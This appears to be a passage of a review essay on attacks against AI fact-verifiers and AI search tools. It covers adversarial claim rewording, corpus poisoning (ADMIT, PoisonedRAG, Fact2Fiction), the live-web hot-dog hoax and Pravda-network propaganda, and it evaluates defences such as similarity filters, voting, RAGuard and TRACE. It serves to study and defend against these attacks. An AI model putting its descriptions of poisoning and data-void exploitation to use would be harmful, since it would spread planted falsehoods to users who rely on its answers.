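Ordinary rewriting seems to do much less harm. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had language models polish scientific claims as a researcher might, for example by correcting the grammar. Eleven models then checked each claim against a table or figure from the claim's source paper, and most showed no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers gave these models the evidence directly and did not select the rewordings that fooled a model. The danger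 therefore seems to come more from disrupting the search and selecting successful rewordings than from machine-polished prose itself.

### Has the meaning changed?

During refinement, Ou and colleagues accept a reworded claim only if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original's and an entailment model predicts that each claim follows from the other. For the final count, they lower the similarity threshold to 0.7 and require only that the two claims do not contradict each other. People review the cases that pass only these looser tests.

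The automatic check raised the share of valid successes from 23.1% to 36.6%, although the share of the surrogate's verdicts that changed was similar with the check (42.1%) and without it (43.3%). Without the check, nearly half of the apparent successes failed the final test of meaning.

However, the looser tests could accept a claim whose meaning has changed. "Kilimanjaro may be in Kenya" doesn't contradict "Kilimanjaro is in Kenya" and shares most of its words, but it is a weaker claim. Several of the strategies would also have trouble passing the stricter test. For instance, if the attacker adds a true statement about trekkers, the longer claim no longer follows from the original. The result then depends on the human review, and Ou and colleagues do not report how many claims people reviewed or how often the reviewers agreed. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020)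 had warned against asking reviewers only whether two texts are similar, because sentences that differ by a few words can seem similar but mean different things.

Bethany and colleagues had three people judge 200 pairs of original and reworded claims. Their agreement on meaning was 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then set their automatic thresholds to exclude every pair the judges had rejected. Because they chose and tested the thresholds on the same 200 pairs, some bad rewordings could still pass in a new sample. The successful rewordings also used words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals, which can change whether a claim is true, since an event can be reported without having happened.

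Hedging had a similar effect in the study by Wu, Ho and colleagues. A more cautious tone made all eleven models more likely to call a claim supported, whether or not the evidence supported it. For claims that the evidence refuted, the probability rose by 2 to 9 percentage points. This may be a reasonable response, since a cautious claim needs less evidence to support it. Four researchers judged 81.8% of a sample of rewordings consistent in meaning with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones were not.

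Some attacks change the facts on purpose, which makes the correct verdict clearer. *NumPert* (2025) alters the numbers in true claims to make them false, and *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) turns true news into false news and checks that the new version contradicts the old. However, these attacks test whether a verifier notices a changed fact, not whether rewording can hide a fact that stays the same.

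### How much of the error belongs to the verifier

Leite and colleagues required a rewritten claim to keep the same correct verdict, but not the identical meaning. An annotator who saw the right evidence but not the original claim judged 690 rewritten claims. The researchers dropped eight techniques that preserved the verdict 80% of the time or less. Among claims rewritten with the remaining 15 techniques, 90.2% kept the same verdict, 8.2% became unverifiable, and 1.6% had their verdict reversed.

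A 10% error rate matters much more when an attacker can choose among rewritings. If each of the 15 rewritings of a claim independently had a 90.2% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one was invalid would be $1 - 0.902^{15}$, or about 79%. In one test, Leite and colleagues always used the rewriting that misled the verifier most, and the verifier's accuracy on FEVER fell to 16% even with the right evidence. Many of those rewritings may have been invalid. DECEIVE-AFC and CAMOUFLAGE have the same weakness, because they keep rewording the claim until the verdict changes, and a rewording can change the verdict by changing the claim's meaning.

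When Leite and colleagues instead averaged over all the techniques, the same verifier's accuracy with the right evidence fell from 94% to 76% on FEVER and from 89% to 73% on FEVEROUS. Invalid rewritings could account for at most about ten of the 17 or 18 points lost. The rest are mistakes that the annotator did not make with the same evidence. I think this is the best available evidence that rewording exposes a real weakness in verifiers, though it comes from small models, a single annotator and a test that did not involve searching.

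None of these studies tested whether people with a search engine would also misjudge the reworded claims. Ou and colleagues had people check that the claims were readable, which doesn't show that people could verify them. CAMOUFLAGE's successful rewordings were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, and their reading level rose from about eighth grade to college. Such claims are harder for people to check, and probably also less likely to spread. A reader who asks a fact-checker about a post in plain words removes the attacker's wording, so the attack is most useful against platforms that automatically check posts as written.

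## False pages and AI answers on the live web

In the laboratory experiments, researchers put false text straight into the evidence collection. On the live web, an attacker has to publish a page, wait for a search engine to index it, and hope it ranks high enough for an AI system to read it. In 2026, journalists and fact-checkers tested how hard this is with general AI search tools, such as ChatGPT and the AI Overviews above Google's search results, rather than dedicated verifiers like DEFAME. Both kinds of system search the web, but a general tool answers whatever the user asks and has no fixed set of verdicts, so it may repeat a false claim that nobody asked it to check.

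### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC published an experiment by its technology reporter Thomas Germain. He had posted an article on his personal website, "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", in which he ranked himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site gets little traffic, but Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's Gemini copied the text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may only have been slower to pick it up.

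Lily Ray, a search consultant who had tipped Germain off, ran a similar test in January. As she describes in Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), she posted an article on her blog about a made-up Google ranking update, adding that Google approved it while eating leftover pizza. Within a day, AI Overviews confirmed the update and repeated the pizza detail, although her site was the only source. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but warned that it did not match Google's formal announcements. ChatGPT could give this warning because Google announces its real updates, whereas hot-dog contests for journalists have no official record to check against.

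Ray wondered whether her site's good reputation among search specialists had helped. Germain's success suggests that an attacker doesn't need one, at least when no other page answers the question. That was the case in both tests, which made them easier. Gizmodo points out that Google's figures showed little or no search interest in journalists eating hot dogs.

The same trick works on some questions that people actually ask. Germain found that a cannabis gummy brand had got an AI tool to describe its products as free from side effects, which is untrue. Searches for hair transplant clinics and companies selling gold retirement accounts produced answers taken from the companies' own press releases. An ordinary search engine might have listed the same pages, but the reader would have seen who published them.

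A false claim on one page can also spread to others. Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It’s Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* describes how Jon Goodey noticed that an AI tool had invented news about a Google update in March 2026, and published it to see what would happen. Some independent search consultants repeated it without checking. Ray believes that automated sites copy one another in the same way, until an invented fact appears to have several sources. A system that looks for agreement between pages would then count copies of one false claim as confirmation.

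### Google's reply and the repeat tests

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google also blamed data voids and said it was trying to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases.

When Gizmodo repeated the hot-dog question after the BBC story, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first listed hypothetical champions. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it as coming from a single misleading or humorous source. This retest doesn't show that the companies had fixed the general weakness, because they may have blocked only this claim, or the systems may have found the BBC story reporting that the contest was invented.

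Another of Germain's hoaxes, about traffic police who were supposedly famous for Hula-Hooping, still worked after the BBC story. During his interview with Scientific American, the host searched for the officers, and the AI Overview named two of the invented officers and described their routines.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at *Business Insider*, tried to take Germain's title and failed. Her article about a later contest ranked her first, but the AI tool she tested still named him. Germain thinks this happened because his claim now appeared on his own site, in several blog posts and in the BBC story, which called it false. If he is right, a report that debunks a claim can make it more prominent in search results, and whoever fills a data void first has an advantage over the next attacker.

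On 15 May, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. According to Search Engine Land, the old definition covered attempts to make pages rank highly, and the new one adds attempts to manipulate the answers of generative AI in Google Search. Google may lower offending sites in the results or remove them. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change created no new rules. Google said the wording only clarified what it already enforced, according to Ticong (2026) in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*. If so, the rules were already in force when Germain's page got through.

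Google can enforce its policy only against manipulation it recognises. Many practices on its list leave traces that software can look for, such as white text on a white background or hundreds of nearly identical pages. A single readable article about a contest leaves no such traces, so Google would have to know that the contest never happened. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports in *AI-чатботи легко обманути* ("AI chatbots are easy to fool") that researchers successfully planted other invented facts after the policy change. The article does not name the researchers or describe their method, so it is weak evidence of how well the policy works.

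### Thirty questions about state propaganda

AI tools did much better when the false stories came from governments and concerned well-reported events. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one asking whether the event had happened and another that assumed it had.

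In June, for example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery and Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise.

In mid-July, NewsGuard's staff put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR also collected ordinary results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, plus AI summaries from the first three. Reviewers checked whether each AI answer challenged the falsehood at the start, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They counted answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled".

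On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the narratives. Six chatbots each answered 30 questions, so about 45 of the 180 answers were muddled or failed completely. The score for any single chatbot is much less certain than the average. A score of 75% on 30 questions has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and probably more, because the questions came in pairs about the same story.

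To compare AI tools with search engines, NPR counted only the AI tools' complete failures. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The standards are lenient for both, since a search engine passes if it shows one good link among several false ones, even if the user never opens it, and a chatbot passes if it adds a caveat to an otherwise misleading answer.

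When asked about a story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had not published the story, which came from a video made to look like its work. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer and again at the end. Someone who read only the first few lines would have believed the story and trusted its supposed source.

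Of the three AI summary products, Google's debunked most of the narratives it answered, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. But Google produced a summary for all but three questions, while Bing did so for fewer than half, so Bing's poor result rests on at most 14 answers, probably to a different mix of questions. Bing no longer shows summaries for the failed questions that the reporters shared with Microsoft, so nobody can repeat that part of the test.

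Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers included useful context and links. Rarity matters for estimating how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, but it matters less for security, since an attacker can choose a rare question and then encourage people to ask it.

### Before and after a fact-check

A published fact-check can give chatbots a source that contradicts a false claim, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about circulating fake content and false claims before and after it wrote about them. The subjects included wars, AI-generated images and stories of royal quarrels. Multiple models gave misinformation at both stages.

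A correction may not help if the search engine does not rank it highly, the chatbot does not search at all, or the model reads the correction and still follows the original story. Fact-checks may still help in the longer term. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found that language models can do much better on such questions once their training data includes fact-checking articles. A before-and-after test over a few days or weeks would miss that benefit if the models had not been retrained.

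Comparing answers from two dates is also difficult because they change for other reasons. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report, describes another study by the charity, in which researchers asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The chatbots were usually right and tended to resist well-established falsehoods. But when asked for the year England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2022 on some days and 2025, when the women's team won the European title, on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

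These errors did not require planted evidence. If a chatbot answers correctly on Monday, repeats a false story on Tuesday and corrects itself on Wednesday, a test on any one of those days would be misleading. The same problem applies to Germain's experiment and its retests. To attribute a change in answers to a planted page or a published correction, researchers would need to ask the same question several times before and after publication, and do the same for similar claims about which nobody published anything new.

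### The Pravda network and the data-void explanation

Governments and their supporters can publish far more than one reporter can. The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, is a Moscow-based group of websites that fills search results with pro-Kremlin stories. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven cited the network's articles, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

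A NewsGuard report from later that year described a fabricated story about Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament. The story imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24, used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice, and claimed he had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. According to TechBriefly (2025), Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta and Perplexity repeated it as fact, and several cited Pravda sites.

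These audits can be read as evidence that the network's huge output influences chatbots. Its pages crowd search results, from which chatbots retrieve the Kremlin's version of events, and may enter the training data of future models, which could then learn it. Lawfare similarly argues that the falsehoods AI systems absorb and repeat are a greater threat than those they create.

The other explanation is that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly because few reliable pages address the same question, in which case most of the network's output would have little effect. Citations should then be concentrated on obscure questions, whereas if volume matters most, chatbots should cite the network even on subjects that reliable outlets have covered thoroughly.

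The 33% figure cannot show which explanation is right. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to have spread, so the figure does not measure how often the network's falsehoods appear in all chatbot answers, or even in all answers about Russia. A chatbot could also have learned the same story from another outlet or from social media. The citations are better evidence because they show that chatbots reached the network's pages, but they do not show what else was available. Outside researchers can investigate further because NewsGuard offers them prompts and examples on request, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*.

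Two results reported by NPR give some support to the data-void explanation. Wack found in a working paper that AI tools present inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the test of 30 questions, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results linked to them. This suggests that chatbots cite these sites mostly because web search returns them, and that propagandists have found no special method for getting chatbots to cite them. Neither result rules out an effect of volume, since reliable pages are often scarce where false ones are abundant.

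The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a study by the startup Forum AI in which four chatbots cited state media such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT in 35% of answers to foreign-policy questions, and ChatGPT did so in 51%. These shares are far higher than one might expect from the debunking rates. But a chatbot may reasonably cite RT to explain what the Russian government claims, so citation counts measure exposure to state media better than they measure successful manipulation. Another limitation is that the startup graded the answers with its own AI model.

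A false answer may cite a state-aligned page without having been caused by it. In the July test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. Those sources may have misled it, or a lack of reliable pages may have caused both the citations and the failures. The published links also do not fully show where an answer came from. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Researchers cannot remove a false page from Google's index and run the system again, as they could with a fixed collection.

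Others are trying the Pravda network's approach. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm built the site with nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government, paid through subcontracts, reportedly to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The volume of text doesn't show whether the site changed any chatbot's answers.

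### Why the obscure invention succeeds

Germain misled chatbots with one page in a day, while state-backed networks with thousands of pages usually failed to do so in July, probably because of the other text that a search returns. A question about journalists who eat hot dogs leads to Germain's page because nobody else has written on the subject. No newspaper reports that a contest in South Dakota did not take place, so the language model receives one clear statement and nothing that contradicts it. The monastery question leads to news reports about the Russian attack, which compete with the false pages. Du and colleagues found a similar difference in the laboratory, where planted text did the most harm to claims that nothing in the collection contradicted.

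The model's training probably adds to the difference. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Russian propaganda, and Gemini described the monastery story as a disinformation campaign meant to shift the blame. Training provides no comparable grounds for doubting a boast about hot dogs, which is harmless and fairly plausible. The form of the question may also matter, because a question about which journalist eats the most hot dogs calls for a name, and the only name available is the false one.

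These explanations are hard to separate because the tests used different questions and took place months apart, and the companies changed their products in between. Reporters are also more likely to write about a hoax that worked than one that failed. A fairer comparison would be to plant several equally plausible harmless claims, publish corrections for half of them, and ask the same systems about all of them many times.

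Even when a political subject has plenty of reliable coverage, an attacker can mislead a system by inventing an obscure fact about a famous person or a major war. There is plenty of reliable reporting on Moldovan politics, but at first the only pages about Grosu's supposed insult were the ones that repeated it. The same was true of the report falsely attributed to *Le Point*. Until someone denies such a story, a search for its details leads back to the forgery.

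A dedicated verifier could make the same mistake. Suppose someone asked DEFAME whether Germain had won the South Dakota contest. The claim contains the best search terms, so his page would probably be among the three results that DEFAME reads, and its text directly supports the claim. DEFAME's rule against evidence newer than the claim would not exclude the page if he had published it before the claim was made. "Not enough information" would be a better verdict, since the only source is the supposed winner. The system would have to consider who wrote the page as well as its content to reach that verdict.

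## Defences and how they fared

Wu and colleagues repeated their ADMIT attack, and He and colleagues their Fact2Fiction attack, on verifiers with added defences. Some defences lowered the success rate considerably, one raised it, and none came close to stopping the attacks. Other researchers report better results, but against weaker attacks or under assumptions that a fact-checker often cannot meet.

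### Filtering out suspicious text

Many filters assume that planted text reads unnaturally. A common measure is perplexity, which is low for text that a language model can predict easily and high for gibberish or odd phrasing. To test such a filter, Wu and colleagues mixed one ADMIT passage with nine clean ones for each of 100 claims per benchmark. The filter rated a planted passage as more suspicious than a clean one only 23% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so the planted text usually scored as more natural than the real evidence. He and colleagues found that the perplexities of Fact2Fiction's texts and clean texts largely overlapped. Both teams report using OpenAI's cl100k_base to measure perplexity, but this is a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and does not assign probabilities, so it is unclear exactly what their figures measure.

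Wu and colleagues also tried a filter that looks for passages whose wording differs from the rest of the search results. It failed because ADMIT's passages overlapped in wording about as much as clean passages did. A third filter, FakeWatch, is a classifier trained on real and fake news. Wu and colleagues gave it 500 planted and 500 clean passages from each benchmark, and it labelled nearly all the planted ones as real.

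FakeWatch had not been trained on text of this kind, but such training helps only somewhat. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on pairs of genuine passages and falsified versions of them. On Natural Questions, it caught 22% to 23% of the falsified passages, and about 85% of the passages it flagged were false. But half of the test passages were false. If only one retrieved passage in ten were false, the same error rates would mean that about 39% of the flagged passages were false, so most of the evidence the filter discarded would be genuine.

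Machine-written passages may not share a style that a filter could learn. Wu and colleagues had four language models attack the claim that KFC has no store in Kentucky. One invented a shocking press conference, another a state regulation, and a third an article in a company magazine. Filters remain useful against cruder attacks, such as homoglyph substitution, which leaves unusual characters in the text.

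The company that provides the attacker's language model can also have the model refuse to write false evidence. Of the nine models that Wu and colleagues tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused, for 6.5% of FEVER claims and 23% of health claims. An attacker could switch to one of the other eight, several of which anyone can download.

### Rewording the claim and searching again

If planted text is retrieved because it copies the claim's words, a verifier might avoid it by rewording the claim before searching. He and colleagues tested this defence at a poisoning rate of 1%. They also tested a filter that removes groups of similar texts (explained below). The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

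| Verifier | Attack | No defence | Claim reworded | Similar texts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 34.2 | 10.0 |
| DEFAME | Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 39.4 | 26.0 |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 35.8 | 35.4 | 13.9 |
| InFact | Fact2Fiction | 46.0 | 39.4 | 26.6 |

Rewording the claim had almost no effect on PoisonedRAG and lowered Fact2Fiction's success by three to seven points. It also did little to protect the much older verifier that Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked. The retrievers in DEFAME and InFact compare meanings, so a reworded claim still retrieves the same planted texts.

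Letting the verifier write its own searches did not help either. Wu and colleagues attacked ReAct agents, which search, reason about the results and search again with new queries. One planted passage per claim reversed between 37% and 65% of verdicts, depending on the benchmark, and five passages reversed between 88% and 94%. The agents found at least 99% of the planted passages. Every new search went to the same poisoned collection, where they were still among the most relevant results.

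Rewording has more promise when the attacker controls the claim instead of the evidence. For claims like those in DECEIVE-AFC, a verifier could first restate the claim in plain words and replace descriptions such as "Africa's tallest peak" with names. Ou and colleagues similarly suggest checking the search queries and retrieved evidence for errors before reaching a verdict, and training the language model on pairs of original and reworded claims. They tested neither idea. The training may teach a model only the rewordings it has seen. In the FEVER 2.0 contest, a team that trained on half of the attackers' claims improved its verifier's resilience by less than four points.

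### Removing texts that resemble one another

An attacker who plants many texts for one claim tends to write nearly the same thing in each. He and colleagues tested a filter that exploits this similarity. They took the filter from TrustRAG, a defence that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025. After each search, the filter sorts the retrieved texts into two groups by their embeddings and discards the more tightly packed group.

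This filter was the most effective defence that He and colleagues tested. It cut PoisonedRAG's success by more than 60% and Fact2Fiction's by about 40%. The filter worked better against PoisonedRAG because all of that attack's texts argue for the whole claim, while Fact2Fiction's answer different questions. On DEFAME, it reduced PoisonedRAG's share of the retrieved texts from 65.6% to 13.4%, but Fact2Fiction's only from 64.8% to 46.2%. He and colleagues conclude that current defences are ineffective against Fact2Fiction, their own attack. That seems too harsh, since the filter prevented about two in five of its reversals.

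The filter was less successful at keeping verdicts correct. With Fact2Fiction on DEFAME, the share of claims with any wrong verdict fell only from 55.8% to 47.2%, while the share with a wrong verdict other than a full reversal rose from 13.4% to 21.2%. Some claims that the filter saved from reversal were apparently labelled "not enough information" or "conflicting evidence" instead. The filter may also have removed good evidence, because genuine reports of the same event resemble one another too, especially when newspapers reprint an agency's story. He and colleagues don't report how the filter affects verdicts when there is no attack. If the attacker plants only one text, the filter has no group of similar false texts to find.

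### More passages and majority votes

Retrieving more passages should help if the collection holds more true evidence than the attacker can plant. In the ADMIT tests, reading ten passages instead of five gave GPT-4o some protection against five planted passages but none against one. It protected Gemini 2.0 Flash more, cutting the success rate of five planted passages from 85% to 60%. But against Qwen2.5-32B, the success rate of a single planted passage rose from 47% to 59%. Some of that rise may not be due to the attack, because Wu and colleagues established the clean verdicts with five passages, and reading five more can change a verdict even when none are planted.

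Another approach limits the influence of each passage. In RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the language model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program then combines the answers, so a false passage cannot affect how the model interprets a true one. In the simplest version for a fact verifier, the model gives a verdict based on each passage, and the program picks the most common verdict.

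Voting makes it possible to prove how much planted text a verdict can survive. Suppose the leading verdict has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$, and the attacker replaces $k$ of the passages. Each replacement can take at most one vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, so the verdict cannot change as long as

$$n_1 - k > n_2 + k$$

If ten passages each produce a vote of "refuted", the attacker can replace four of them and still lose by six votes to four. Replacing a fifth produces a tie. If the original vote is seven to three, the verdict survives one replacement but not two. The guarantee holds however persuasive the false passages are, because each passage gets only one vote.

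The guarantee does not protect a claim with only one true passage. With $n_1 = 1$ and $n_2 = 0$, a single replacement could put the attacker ahead by one vote to none. Even if the true passage remains, one false passage ties the vote and two win it. This is common because most FEVER claims need only one piece of evidence. The other nine of ten retrieved passages will often be irrelevant to the claim, and the verifier has to ignore them. If they counted as votes for "not enough information", they would outvote the true passage even without an attack. Voting also fails on claims that combine facts from two passages, such as the one about the Rodney King riots, because neither passage can settle the claim alone.

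Wu and colleagues tested voting with five planted passages per claim. The undefended rates in the table match those for GPT-4o reading ten passages, so about half of those passages were false. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | No defence | One vote per passage | One vote per group | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 63 | 93 | 54 | 33 |
| HealthVer | 59 | 78 | 43 | 47 |
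| SciFact | 82 | 98 | 52 | 62 |
| Climate-FEVER | 67 | 87 | 48 | 43 |

Giving each passage a vote helped the attacker on every benchmark. The five planted passages probably all supported the same verdict, while some of the five clean ones did not address the claim. Voting also gives every passage the same weight, however specific it is. Without voting, GPT-4o could compare the passages and sometimes relied on the true ones because they were more specific.

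Voting by group worked better. The verifier sorted the passages into three groups by similarity, judged each group as a whole and took the majority verdict. Similar planted passages tend to fall into the same group, where they share a single vote. Like the filter that removes similar texts, this defence relies on planted passages resembling one another.

In the last defence, consolidation, the language model writes a passage about the claim from memory. It then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups, proposes an answer for each group and chooses the answer it is most confident in. Consolidation nearly halved the attack success rate on FEVER, whose claims concern well-known facts that GPT-4o has probably memorised. It did worse than group voting on the scientific and health claims. A model's memory should help even less with claims about recent events.

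### Training a verifier to follow its evidence

Some verifiers ignore the evidence and predict the verdict from the claim's wording. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay addressed this in 2021 with VitaminC, a training set of more than 400,000 claim-evidence pairs built largely from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. For example, if an editor updated a film's earnings from $40 million to $60 million, the claim that it earned more than $50 million would be false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. The two sentences are otherwise almost identical, so a model can only get both right by using the number. Training on such pairs raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on adversarial tests of fact verification.

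This training makes a verifier less likely to be misled by a claim's wording or to overlook a small but decisive detail. It does not help the verifier detect false evidence, and it may make planted evidence more effective. If an attacker changes the $60 million to $40 million, a well-trained model will follow the change, because its training rewarded doing so. A model less sensitive to such details might ignore the altered number and keep the correct verdict by accident. Abdelnabi and Fritz saw a similar effect when they hid evidence from KGAT, which often still answered "refuted", possibly because of how the false claims were worded.

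Language models can also rely on either the evidence they are given or what they learned in training. In the ADMIT tests, attacks succeeded less often when the model's memory, the clean evidence and the correct answer all agreed. A model trained to disregard its memory would presumably lose some of that protection, but one that relied on memory too much would miss real changes, such as a new prime minister. Relying closely on evidence is therefore safer when the attacker controls only the claim, but more dangerous when the attacker controls the evidence. A model that could also judge whether evidence is reliable would avoid this trade-off, but contrasting pairs don't teach this because they don't show which sentences are trustworthy.

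### RAGuard and the effect of removing a document

In July 2026, Kumar and colleagues reported that RAGuard reduced the measured success of poisoning attacks on question answering to zero. RAGuard has two layers. The first trains the retriever to rank genuine passages above falsified versions of them. The second tests each retrieved document by removing it and having the language model answer again. It gives document $i$ the score

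$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda \max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is removed. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the experiments. RAGuard discards the document with the highest score before producing the final answer.

Suppose someone asks when Starrcade began, and one of five retrieved documents gives the false year 1988, which the model repeats. Removing the false document changes the answer to 1983, which has a similarity of 0.6 to the original answer, and lowers the uncertainty by 0.4. The false document therefore scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Removing an irrelevant document changes nothing, so it scores 0. These figures are invented, and in practice the two years might be rated so similar that the false document would score much lower, a problem that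 Kumar and colleagues acknowledge.

| Share of samples poisoned | Retriever | Success without the removal test | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 10.1% | 0% |
| 10% | Trained on falsified passages | 7.2% | 0% |
| 30% | Ordinary | 5.3% | 0% |
| 30% | Trained on falsified passages | 6.8% | 0% |

The zeros are limited evidence of protection because the undefended attacks rarely succeeded. Kumar and colleagues calculated the rates only for questions with a planted document among the retrieved candidates, which left 69 questions at 10% and 190 at 30%. The rates correspond to seven, five, ten and thirteen successful attacks. With no successes among 69 questions, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Training the retriever had no clear benefit against attacks. When 5% of the samples were poisoned, three attacks succeeded against the trained retriever and two against the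 ordinary one.

Kumar and colleagues also don't report how often the defended system answered correctly. A system that stopped giving useful answers would have an attack success rate of zero as well, and in fact-checking it would leave false claims unrefuted.

RAGuard's assumptions exclude many of the attacks on fact verifiers. It assumes that nobody has manipulated the question, which rules out reworded claims, and that a true document exists somewhere in the collection, which rules out data voids. The tests also placed at most one false document among the results for each question, whereas ADMIT and PoisonedRAG can both plant five. If two documents give the same false answer, removing either one leaves the other, so the answer stays the same and neither looks suspicious. Kumar and colleagues describe this as the central weakness of their method and propose removing documents in several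 rounds, but they have not yet published results for that approach or for PoisonedRAG.

The removal test can also flag the best evidence as an attack. When only one true passage refutes a claim and nobody has planted anything, removing that passage changes the verdict from "refuted" to "not enough information", so the passage may well get the highest score. The test also takes a lot of computation, because a system that reads five documents has to generate six answers before the final one.

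Keyword search is a defence against only some attacks. The falsified passages almost never succeeded when the system used BM25, a standard keyword retriever. They kept the keywords of the originals, so they gained no advantage in its ranking. But BM25 retrieved all of ADMIT's passages, which begin with likely search queries.

### Tracing the answer that planted passages share

A defender can look for a suspicious answer instead of suspicious documents. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present a method called TRACE and test it against PoisonedRAG. TRACE measures how strongly each word in a retrieved document influences the probability that the language model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several documents, TRACE treats them as a possible planted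 answer and repeats the measurement with those words in place of the opening phrase. It raises an alarm if influential words again recur across documents. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so a defender who can only send queries to a commercial model cannot use it.

With thresholds set to balance missed attacks against false alarms, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean searches, averaged over three models and three benchmarks. With looser thresholds, it detected over 90% of attacks for nearly all models. At that setting, it also identified the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two benchmarks and over 70% on the third, which could help an investigator find out what a campaign is trying to promote.

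False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 questions were under attack, TRACE would correctly flag about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,300 of the others, so only 6% of its alarms would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screening step, not as a reason to block an answer. TRACE also raises false alarms when several sources legitimately agree, which is normally the best evidence a fact-checker can have. In their tests on 17 clean searches where at least three documents supported the correct answer, it raised an alarm in 39% of evaluations.

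TRACE may not transfer to fact-checking, and Chen and colleagues warn that they have not tested it on true-or-false questions. To reduce noise, it ignores words that already appear in the question. It would therefore ignore "English" in the claim that Telemundo is an English-language network, even though that is the false answer it has to find. The method might do better when an attacker tries to discredit a true claim, because the planted evidence then has to introduce a different fact.

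TRACE also cannot detect attacks that plant a single passage. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker who plants fewer documents succeeds less often. That is true of PoisonedRAG, but one ADMIT passage still reversed 38% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

### Judging the source and checking its claims

The defences so far examine mainly what the evidence says, but a human fact-checker would also ask who published it. Checking the publisher would have helped with the hot-dog champion, whose only source was his own website. It could also expose ADMIT passages presented as reporting a World Health Organization finding, if the verifier could see that they came from an unrelated site. The ADMIT tests did not include source information, and Wu and colleagues recommend defences that track where evidence comes from.

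There is some evidence that source information helps. Ge and colleagues found that language models handled conflicting web pages better when told about the sources' reputations, but no attacker had created those conflicts. An attacker would choose a source with a good reputation. A rating for Wikipedia or Quora is little help in judging a particular passage, which anyone could have written. An attacker can also buy the expired domain of a respected organisation or imitate a news outlet, as the forgers of the Digi24 story did. Strict rules can also exclude the first accurate report of a local event, which may come from a site that nobody has rated.

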